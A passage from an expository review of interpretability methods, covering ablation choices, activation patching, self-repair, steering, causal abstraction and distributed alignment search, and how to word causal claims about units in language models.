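Zero and mean ablation can give very different results when a unit's average activation is far from zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on positive reviews and 8 on negative ones, and the next layer subtracts 9 to get a sentiment score of +1 or −1. Mean ablation sets the neuron to 9, so every review scores 0 and the score no longer separates positive from negative reviews. Zero ablation gives every review a score of −9, far below the −1 that negative reviews normally get.

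If a neuron's activation is 9 on every input, it carries no information about the input, and mean ablation correctly has no effect. But zero ablation shifts the next layer's result by 9 and could make the neuron look essential.

Ablation can do two kinds of damage, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model was using, while spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or as unlike anything in its training data. Mean ablation of the sentiment neuron only deletes information, while zero ablation also inserts false information.

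Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation, though. If a unit is at 0 on 90% of inputs and at 10 on the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. If the next layer responds to anything above 0.5, mean ablation triggers a false response on 90% of inputs, whereas zero ablation causes an error on only 10%. Morcos and colleagues found that zeroing did significantly less damage than mean ablation in networks that classify small photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that the better choice depended on the activation function, the training method and the order in which researchers removed the neurons. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using a neuron's most common value instead, because activations often cluster around a single peak.

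Optimal ablation uses gradient descent to find the constant replacement that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from such replacements to spoofing. They measured this in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. If zeroing a typical component raised the loss by 0.9, they would attribute about 0.8 of that to spoofing. The ratios may differ for single neurons, which Li and Janson didn't test here.

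The order of importance changed too. The correlation with rankings from counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

But optimal ablation can make a unit look unimportant when the model needs its output. The neuron that is always at 9 would score zero, because the best constant is 9. That score is right for measuring how much information the neuron carries, but the model would still fail without the neuron.

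### Choosing what to compare

Counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching, also lets researchers choose which information to change. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Researchers could find where the model represents the language by patching in values from an Italian translation, or where it represents the landmark by patching in values from "The Louvre is in". If they zeroed a unit instead, the answer might change because the unit carried either kind of information, or because it carried the information that the sentence is about a location.

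Causal tracing instead corrupts the subject of the sentence with random noise. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated it on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts and compared noise with swapping in another subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. With noise, the effect of restoring MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was two to five times lower across the settings tested when subjects were swapped. In GPT-2 small, the two methods also picked out different attention heads as important for the sentences about Mary and John.

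Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it normally never reaches. One attention head in the first layer usually helps by detecting the repeated name, but under noise it seemed to hurt. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern, so the experiment was no longer measuring its normal function. They don't conclude that noise generally inflates results, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peaks.

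### Why an ablation with no effect doesn't show disuse

If either of two units is enough to produce a behaviour, removing only one doesn't change the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate. When units are tested one at a time, copying corrupted values into a normal run identifies neither unit, while copying normal values into a corrupted run identifies both. If the behaviour needs both units, as in an AND gate, only the first procedure identifies them.

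Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the difference as

effect of corrupting a unit = effect of restoring it + interaction

For the OR gate, restoring one unit raises the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1, while corrupting it leaves the output at 1, an effect of 0. The interaction is therefore −1. A negative interaction hides the "backup" heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when researchers remove the main name-copying heads. Restoring and corrupting ranked attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996, on a grammar task in which the paired prompts differed by one word. The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium when the researchers replaced the names in the sentences about Mary and John with unrelated ones.

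The effects of ablation also aren't additive. In GPT-2 small, removing the 26 heads known to perform that task lowered the preference for the right name by about 4.7, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

A second reason for weak ablation results is self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for what researchers removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, while it completed factual sentences. They measured the top answer's logit, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. When they replaced an attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs that normally lowered the answer's logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes together restored about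 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a component as unimportant because ablating it has little effect, since important components may be the most robust to ablation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models in several families and found self-repair on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

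Part of this self-repair is a side effect of how the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before producing its output. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream slightly, so the model multiplies what remains by a larger factor. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head increases the scaling by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may explain about 30% of self-repair, though they consider the figure rough.

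Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects and changes the total by only 0.3. It is then unclear whether the head's "true" effect is 1 or 0.3.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of cancelling explains self-repair in general. They had four chat models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers gave these main neurons values between the one they had on a statement and the one they had on a matched statement of the opposite kind. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict:

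contribution = own part + γ × dose

A dose of +1 leaves the main neurons at their normal values, and −1 gives them their values on the opposite statement. The later units' contributions changed roughly linearly with the dose, whereas a backup unit that switched on only after a loss of signal would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A negative slope means that the unit opposes the main neurons during normal runs and opposes them less as their signal weakens.

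This is good evidence that much of what looks like repair is existing opposition fading. But it covers only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units because those units' output vectors promoted or suppressed words like "true" and "false". They acknowledge that other models or tasks could have backups that stay idle until something fails.

Components often oppose each other in normal runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the size of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

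*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding hidden backups by removing the main components first and then testing the others. Researchers can also check whether a unit's effect stays the same when another unit changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) did this for a connection between two heads in GPT-2 small by patching both at once. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. Single measurements can therefore be reliable, but researchers have to test this for each pair.

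### Why a damaging ablation doesn't show a role

Removing a unit can also do damage that has little to do with its normal function, because ablation can put a model in a state that no input would produce and that training didn't prepare it for. Hu and colleagues cite a parallel from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbed other circuits, which made the region seem more important to singing than it is.

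Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows how extreme a replacement value can be. If a unit's value is a on the input and a′ on the matched input, and m is halfway between them, then replacing it with v gives

dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The sentiment neuron has a value of 10 on positive reviews and 8 on negative ones. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is nine times as far from the midpoint as its value on a real negative review. This is a dose of −9 on a positive review, which damages the model's performance, and +9 on a negative review, which exaggerates the right answer.

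Mean ablation can be extreme too when a unit's values on a pair of inputs barely differ. If the values are 9.6 and 9.4, replacing them with the overall mean of 9 gives a dose of −5 on the first input. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation reached doses with a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of statements has a roughly equal chance of leaving the unit alone or reversing it.

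Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changed the length of the residual stream the most, or holding the rescaling fixed during the experiment. Neither fully removes the problem. A value can be normal for one unit and still be abnormal in combination with the other units' values.

### Ablating a neuron

Zeroing a neuron removes everything it writes to the residual stream, so the result reflects the whole neuron rather than any one concept it helps represent. The effect can also be the opposite of what the neuron's label suggests. For example, zeroing the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B while it is writing the reverse of "again" makes "again" more likely.

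Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on a matched input tests a narrower question, but it doesn't separate concepts that share the neuron. In the earlier two-neuron example, X = 10 and Y = 5 gave activations (11, 2). If X were 0 and Y still 5, neuron 1 would be at 3. Copying that value into the original run gives (3, 2), which represents X = 3.6 and Y = 0.2. The two inputs differed only in X, yet the patch removed almost all of Y and left more than a third of X, because neuron 2 kept its old value and both concepts depend on both neurons.

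A single-neuron ablation can therefore show, at most, that the neuron's output matters for a given behaviour on given inputs, compared with a stated replacement. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence for their main neurons meets that standard well, because the paired statements differed in only one detail and the replacement values came from real runs. To conclude that such a neuron represents only truth, researchers would also have to show that other behaviours survive its removal.

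### Ablating a direction

To ablate a direction v, researchers usually subtract the activation vector's projection onto it:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Projecting out v also removes part of every other concept whose direction isn't perpendicular to v. The fraction lost along the concept's own direction is the square of its cosine similarity to v. With a cosine similarity of 0.6, a concept loses 36% of its strength, falling from 10 to 6.4. Each loss may be small when directions are nearly perpendicular, but a residual stream that represents many concepts could have thousands of such losses.

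Projection is also a form of zero ablation. If the activations have an average value of 9 along v, projecting out v shifts them by 9 on a typical input, even if the direction carries little information. Subtracting only the deviation from the average avoids this:

h′ = h − (v · h − average)v

Researchers often compare the effect of removing a direction v with the effect of removing random directions. The comparison is fair only if the changes are equally large. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a vector of length 64 typically has a projection of about 1 onto a random direction. If its projection onto v is 20, removing v changes the vector about 20 times as much, so even a meaningless v could have a larger effect than the random direction. A better control subtracts a random vector of length 20.

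Random comparisons are useful because large ratios can arise easily. Kadu and colleagues tested whether patching two sites together revealed an interaction that patching them separately would mostly miss. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible under joint patching as under separate patching. Random candidate interactions sometimes had ratios close to ten too, so the researchers compared each prediction with 200 random candidates. The prediction beat 95% of them in 180 runs, which is more convincing than the factor of ten.

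Even a well-controlled effect doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that patches can work through a normally dormant pathway, as in the subspace patching illusion.

### Ablating a dictionary latent

Latents have an advantage for ablation because they are zero on most tokens, which usually makes zero a natural value to set them to. But if researchers set a latent to zero and feed the new reconstruction to the model, they also delete the part of the original activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

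Write z for the latent values before the edit, z′ for the values after it, and b for the decoder's constant offset. The error is

e = h − (b + Dz)

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding this error back:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The second form shows that the edit changes the original activation vector only by the decoder vectors of the latents that the researcher altered.

Suppose h is (6, 4, 3), b is zero, and the SAE has two latents with decoder vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The latents have values 5 and 4, so the reconstruction is (5, 4, 0) and the error is (1, 0, 3). The next layer computes the first number in its input plus twice the third, and triggers a behaviour if the total is above 6.

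| Edit | Activation vector | Total | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 4, 3) | 12 | Yes |
| Reconstruction, both latents kept | (5, 4, 0) | 5 | No |
| Reconstruction, latent 1 set to zero | (0, 4, 0) | 0 | No |
| Latent 1 set to zero, error kept | (1, 4, 3) | 7 | Yes |

The reconstruction alone stops the behaviour. With the error kept, removing latent 1 lowers the total by 5 and the behaviour continues. Comparing only the first and third rows would therefore wrongly suggest that latent 1 is necessary for the behaviour. Comparing the two reconstructions would also mislead, because the behaviour is already absent before the researcher removes anything.

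Keeping the error can leave part of a concept in place after an ablation. In the example, the SAE had underestimated the value in the first position, so 1 of its 6 units remains. If that position represented a concept, a sixth of the concept would remain. Other latents may also carry the concept, as with the eleven latents for San Francisco. A weak effect could therefore mean that the model doesn't need the concept or that the latent held only part of it. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that keeping the error doesn't guarantee a natural activation vector.

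### Steering with each unit

Steering tests whether adding a vector at a given strength, on given prompts, is enough to change behaviour. It doesn't show when the neuron or latent the vector came from would normally become active.

Some researchers hold a unit at a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Holding a latent at 50 adds 50 times the latent's decoder vector on a token where it was at 0, and 42 times on a token where it was at 8. Holding a unit at a high value is also partly an ablation, because the unit no longer varies between tokens and the model loses any information that variation carried.

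Strong steering can also weaken everything else in the residual stream. Suppose the stream has length 100 and researchers add a perpendicular vector of length 50. The total length becomes about 112, and the model's rescaling shrinks the original contents by about 11%. With an added vector of length 300, they shrink by about 68%. A change in behaviour could then come from the added concept or from the weakening of the others. Comparing the result with that of a random vector of the same length helps distinguish the two, because the random vector causes the same shrinkage.

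A unit's effect at extreme strengths is a poor guide to its effect at normal ones. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the response was linear only between the values that the neurons had on matched statements, and it levelled off beyond that range. Scaling down the effect at seven times the normal strength would therefore not have given the effect at normal strength. Testing several strengths, including some within the unit's usual range, would show whether the unit has any effect in that range.

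Failed steering is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use a vector. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs extreme strengths because the next layer cancels part of what researchers add. A vector the model uses might therefore fail at moderate strength. It might also fail because the researcher added it at the wrong layer or token.

### Controls

Lamsiyah and colleagues name four controls, which rule out different explanations and can't substitute for one another:

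| Control | What researchers do | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Null edit | Run the whole procedure without changing the unit, for example by substituting an unaltered reconstruction | The procedure itself causes the effect |
| Matched magnitude | Make an equally large change with random vectors or comparable units | Any change of that size would have the same effect |
| Naturally occurring values | Use only values that the unit has on real inputs, preferably matched ones | The effect comes from a value the unit never normally has |
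| Off-target measures | Measure other concepts, other tasks and general text prediction | The edit damages the model broadly or affects a different concept |

Random controls should also account for how researchers selected the unit. If they ablated 1,000 neurons and reported the most damaging one, they should test that neuron on new inputs or compare it with the most damaging of 1,000 random changes. Otherwise, chance and selection could explain some of the difference between the neuron's effect and the control's.

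If an experiment gives similar results with two types of ablation, the replacement value is less likely to have produced them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation and, because zero is an arbitrary value, repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

The number of tests also matters, especially with resampling, where replacement values are drawn at random. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a result as an average over stated sets of inputs and interventions, with a margin of error. For a score between 0 and 1, about 740 randomly drawn tests guarantee a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence. This holds only if researchers fix the number of tests in advance. If they keep checking the average and stop when it looks good, they need a wider margin to account for the repeated checks.

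## How can one test whether a model itself uses a unit?

Hu and colleagues recommend predicting what should change and what shouldn't, because knowing that a unit affects the output doesn't reveal its role. The causal abstraction framework makes such predictions precise by stating the hypothesis as a simple algorithm with named variables, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". The algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable matches some part of the network, and changing the variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

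The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. Researchers copy the proposed unit's value from a source run into a base run, make the same swap in the algorithm the model is hypothesized to implement, and compare the model's answer with the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two answers agree.

### One swap that should change the answer and one that shouldn't

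Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It receives two pairs of items and answers "yes" if both pairs contain identical items or both contain different ones. The proposed algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. If each item is 0 or 1, the network's first layer is

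neuron 1 = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), neuron 2 = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

neuron 3 = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), neuron 4 = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Neurons 1 and 2 are both zero when the two items in the first pair are identical, and one of them is active when the items differ. The later layers output "yes" if both pairs have an active neuron or neither does.

Suppose both pairs in the base input are (0, 1). The four neurons then have the values 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes". The variable to test is whether the two values in the first pair are identical.

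| First pair in the source | Answer the algorithm predicts | Swap neurons 1 and 2 | Swap neuron 1 only | Swap neuron 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), identical | No | No | Yes | No |
| (1, 0), different | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Neuron 2 by itself passes the test in which the answer should change. It fails the other test because copying its zero from (1, 0) makes the network treat the first pair as identical. Only the two neurons together behave like the variable.

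Both kinds of test are necessary, because a unit with no effect passes whenever the answer should stay the same. If the answer should stay the same for 80% of the pairs in an experiment, such a unit scores 80%. Asiaee makes the related point that an experiment that swaps each variable with probability 0.1 supports different claims from one that swaps each with probability 0.5, even about the same explanation.

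### Learning what to swap

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which part to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that found the name-order direction in GPT-2, learns it. If R is a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length one, the swap is

patched = base + RᵀR(source − base)

Training adjusts only R, not the network or the algorithm, to make the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained on the same-or-different task found no sets of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. They found that rotating the activations was enough to reveal the variables, so directions were better units than neurons in that network.

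The danger is that the search is trained on the same test used to judge its result. A variation on another of their examples shows the problem. Let p be 1 if the first pair is identical and −1 if it isn't, and let q be the same for the second pair. The answer is then r = pq, where 1 means "yes". Suppose that a network computes r in one step, stores p and r side by side, and outputs r, and that no later step uses the stored p.

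Someone could still describe the network's state by p and q, because q = pr. Swapping in a different value of p while holding q fixed then also changes r. For example, if p and r are both 1, then q is 1, and changing p to −1 forces r to −1. The answer flips, as the algorithm with two separate checks predicts. The network passes every such test even though p has no effect on its answer, because under this description changing p also changes r.

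No linear map could do this, because the same change in p has to lower r on some inputs and raise it on others. A linear map always turns the same difference between runs into the same change.

### With an unrestricted map, almost any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this problem. Under fairly mild conditions, if researchers may use any reversible map to redescribe the activations, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation vector at each layer produces each possible answer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the map can then act as a lookup table that identifies the two inputs from their activations and substitutes a vector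 that gives the algorithm's predicted answer.

The proof doesn't show that training can find such a map, so experiments tested whether it can. On the same-or-different task, a nonlinear map reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, nonlinear maps reached 100% on language models with random weights. A random model can't do the task, so the map must have supplied much of the solution.

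Linear maps were more informative. In a language model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for linear representations, but said they couldn't justify the inference formally. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task.

In reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to an old argument in philosophy that, under a loose enough definition, every physical system carries out every computation. In their view, the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map lets researchers control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they don't think every such match explains the network, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has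 tried. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down.

One of the 2025 experiments supports their criterion. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. Tests on new sentences with names from training had not exposed this problem.

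Under this reply, the definition of implementation stands, but a high score no longer justifies concluding that the model uses the unit. Restricting the search to linear maps makes that conclusion safer, but it assumes that models store information linearly, which is reasonable but could be wrong. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that was represented nonlinearly, but small recurrent networks do contain such variables.

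### Neurons, directions and latents on the same tests

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark to compare units on this kind of test. It asks whether a unit carries one attribute of a city, person or object without carrying the others. Given "Paris is in the continent of", a model should answer "Europe". If researchers copy the proposed continent unit from a run on a sentence about Tokyo, the answer should become "Asia". If they do the same with "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French". The benchmark scores both:

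Cause = share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value

Iso = share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

The average of Cause and Iso can mislead when reported alone. If copying the entire activation vector turned Paris into Tokyo completely, Cause would be 100%, Iso would be near zero, and the average would be about 50%. A unit with no effect would also score 50%. A perfect score may be impossible because a model may not store two attributes separately.

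On Llama 2 7B, a version of DAS trained to satisfy both requirements at once performed best, ahead of SAE latents, probe directions and selected coordinates of the activation vector. This favours learned directions, but the comparison was uneven because DAS was trained on the swaps themselves, while the SAE was trained only to reconstruct activations. Huang and colleagues also chose the SAE latents using a classifier based on their activity rather than their effects.

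Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, made a broader comparison, and DAS again found the best units. SAE latents did no better than "neurons", even though this benchmark tests latents more fairly by learning which ones to swap from the effects of swapping them. But these "neurons" are the coordinates of a hidden vector. The units in RAVEL likewise came from vectors of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama 2 7B's residual stream. Neither benchmark tests neurons inside an MLP, so they don't conflict with the 2026 results in which MLP neurons formed circuits about as small as those made of latents.

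*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later methods with nonlinear parts substantially raised the scores for finding variables. The theorem about nonlinear maps makes such gains hard to interpret, although MIB's hidden test set offers some protection because its sentences about names use new names and objects. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a new unit, learned without labels, that uses the local geometry of activation space. In two of the benchmark's settings, it consistently beat the other unsupervised units and often came close to the supervised ones. So the poor results for SAE latents don't rule out every unit learned without labels.

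### What an average score can hide

The unit that scores best on a benchmark can still match the variable poorly. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained the two-requirement version of DAS to find a unit for a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B. The unit's interchange accuracy on new data was only 14.3%. They then looked for groups of cities within which nearly every swap gave the predicted answer. The clearest groups were English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, with about 98% accuracy in each.

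That 98% is weaker evidence than it looks. When people in both cities speak Spanish, swapping the language should change nothing, so a unit with no effect would also pass. Swaps between different languages were the more important test, and most of them failed.

Groups of inputs can also show what a unit carries. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to work out whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are simple comparisons between symbols. DAS found a unit for the final answer partway through the computation, with an accuracy of 0.78. In one group of inputs on which the unit worked, "A and B" was usually false, which made the answer the same as C, so the unit seems to have carried only the value of C.

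The score fits this reading. Suppose A, B and C are each true half the time. If C is true in the source, a unit that carries only C always gives the predicted answer. If C is false in the source, the network's answer depends on "A and B" in the base, while the prediction depends on "A and B" in the source, and these agree 62.5% of the time. The expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81. A unit that perfectly carries a different variable can therefore score near 0.8.

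In a third case, Gemma 2 2B had to recall which person went with which object in a list of ten groups. A proposed variable for a group's position worked well for the first three groups and the last, but badly for those in between. SAE latents helped predict which inputs the variable would work on. Selecting inputs by latents gave 98% accuracy, compared with 90% when Li and colleagues selected them by position.

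### Linear searches can find false matches too

MIB includes an addition task, and one natural hypothesis is that the model computes a "carry" variable, which is true when the ones digits add up to more than 9. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but DAS with an ordinary rotation could not find this variable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allowed slightly more freedom by following the rotation with a linear map on just two coordinates. The resulting unit controlled the carry well. In this test, copying the unit's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

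They argue that the model doesn't use this unit. Such a false match, which they call a parasite feature, needs only one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, even if the model never connects them. Suppose d is 1 on sums with a carry and −1 on the others. Suppose also that s is 0 on all these inputs, but that pushing it below −3 lowers the answer by 10 and pushing it above 3 raises the answer by 10. If the base has a carry and the source doesn't, swapping along any single direction in this plane can lower s by at most 1, which isn't enough. A general linear map can instead describe the same plane by

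z₁ = d + 0.2s

z₂ = d

Swapping z₁ and keeping z₂ makes z₁ equal −1 while d stays at 1. That is possible only if s is −10, so the answer falls by 10. If both inputs have a carry, the swap does nothing, as the hypothesis predicts, and the unit passes both kinds of test.

The clearest evidence that this happens in real models comes from a test of a grammar rule that English doesn't have. The researchers searched Pythia-1B for a unit that makes verbs singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. All the subjects were singular, but they still found a unit that shifted the verbs this way. Pythia had no reason to learn this rule, so the unit's success is little evidence of how the model itself handles grammar.

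The directions that Makelov and colleagues found are a special case, in which the separating direction has no effect on the output. In a parasite feature, the model may use both directions, but for different purposes. Wu and colleagues had argued that the earlier directions might be hidden causal structure, but this is harder to argue for a gender rule that the model doesn't follow. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define when two directions in a network are unrelated. They also prove that rotations alone can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

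### Checks beyond the final answer

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange accuracy compares only final outputs. It ignores the algorithm's other variables and how they depend on one another. To find out whether the model uses a unit, researchers also have to look at what happens before and after it.

Researchers can start by checking whether the part of the unit that changes the output also varies on ordinary inputs. For the carry unit, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to many points in its two-dimensional plane and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. All ordinary inputs lay in a middle region where the answer stayed the same. By contrast, for a real rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, ordinary sentences already lay where the model produces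 the verb form that matches their subject.

Ablation is another check. Removing the carry unit's plane lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. About 45% of two-digit sums carry from the ones column, so removing the model's only record of the carry should have lowered accuracy far more. Self-repair could hide some of the effect, and the researchers treat the result as strong evidence rather than proof. They were also able to link the same carry signal to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carry variable should produce.

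The hypothesis may also predict intermediate quantities. The small same-or-different network has a second layer, in which neuron 7 is active when the first pair differs and neuron 8 is active when the second pair differs. In the base input, both are at 1. Copying neurons 1 and 2 from an identical pair should lower neuron 7 to 0, leave neuron 8 at 1, and change the answer to "no". Forcing neuron 6, also in the second layer, to a high value could produce "no" too, but neuron 7 would stay at 1. This would show that the intervention did not change the network's computation of whether the first pair differs. Finding the matching quantities in a real model takes more work.

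An intervention may also have unintended effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that steering one unit often affects many concepts, even in idealised settings. Showing that two units occupy separate spaces did not establish that each affects only one concept.

Finally, the result should hold on new inputs that differ in relevant ways. RAVEL tests this by holding out some entities, such as cities, or some sentence templates. A more demanding test is to use the variable to predict when the model will succeed. Geiger and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment that used the task of checking whether a price lies between two numbers. The researchers found the relevant variables with linear maps, then used them to predict the model's behaviour on altered versions of the task, such as prices in Turkish lira, where other prediction methods could fail. A false match fitted to the original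 prompts would be unlikely to help predict behaviour on the altered versions.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

More than one explanation may pass even these checks. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single network can match many different algorithms. This problem is separate from parasite features, because a network might match only one algorithm through a false connection, or match several without any obvious flaw in any of them.

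The network that stores p and r can be described in two ways, because any two of p, q and r determine the third. Researchers could say that it stores the results of two separate checks (p and q), or the result of one check and the finished answer (p and r). These descriptions differ on whether the network compares two results. Swaps can't distinguish them if every redescription is allowed, but changing p and r separately shows that only r affects the output.

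Two explanations can also give the same algorithm but different units. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same network can align with the same algorithm in several ways. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each variable. A claim that a model contains a carry variable could therefore be right even if the unit proposed for it is wrong.

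Joshi and colleagues conclude that evidence usually narrows the possibilities to a class of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. A new kind of test can likewise narrow the class further. For instance, "(A and B) or C" is true in the same cases as "(A or C) and (B or C)", so no test of GPT-2's answers alone could show which formula it had learned. Li and colleagues found a unit that almost perfectly matched "A and B", which is a step in only the first formula.

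## What should a causal claim state, and what evidence does each kind need?

Tests of a unit usually leave several explanations possible, and a well-worded causal claim makes clear which ones. Two position papers from 2026 propose standards for wording these claims, and both include an audit of how well published papers meet them.

### Three rungs of evidence

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which sorts causal questions into three rungs. From lowest to highest, they are association (what goes together), intervention (what happens, on average, when someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in one particular case). Evidence from one rung can't by itself establish a claim on a higher rung.

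Their main example is refusal, when a chat model declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. They can't say that the layer computes refusal, because something in an earlier layer could cause both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that this intervention affects refusal on the prompts they tested. This doesn't show that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A counterfactual claim would be that the model complied with a particular request but would have refused if its activations had differed in a stated way.

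An average effect doesn't show which individual answers changed. Researchers can find out by running the network on the same prompt with and without the intervention, keeping any random choices fixed. Medical trials can't make this comparison for a single patient, who either takes the drug or doesn't. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching still doesn't establish a counterfactual, because it doesn't include a model of what should stay fixed. This seems too strict for claims about activations, since the network itself determines how everything downstream responds. The objection is stronger for claims about concepts. To say that a model would have complied if it hadn't recognised a request as harmful, researchers need to know that their intervention removed that recognition and nothing else.

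### What to state

Joshi and colleagues ask authors to name the estimand, the interventions and the alternatives left open. The estimand is the exact quantity an experiment is meant to measure. In a study of refusal, it might be the average change in refusal rate, over a stated set of harmful requests, after projecting one direction out of layer 12.

If intervening on a direction makes a model refuse much less often, the direction might represent either the decision to refuse or the recognition of harm. Researchers could try to distinguish these by asking the model whether each request is harmful, with and without the intervention. If the direction represents only the decision to refuse, the answers should stay the same. Until someone runs that test, a paper reporting the drop in refusals should mention both possibilities.

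The alternatives also depend on the examples researchers used to find the unit. If all the honest answers in a dataset are formal and all the dishonest ones are casual, a direction that separates them could be about honesty or formality. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a label as a property of the unit and the examples together. They also warn against naming individual axes when an experiment has shown only that a plane matters, because many pairs of directions span the same plane.

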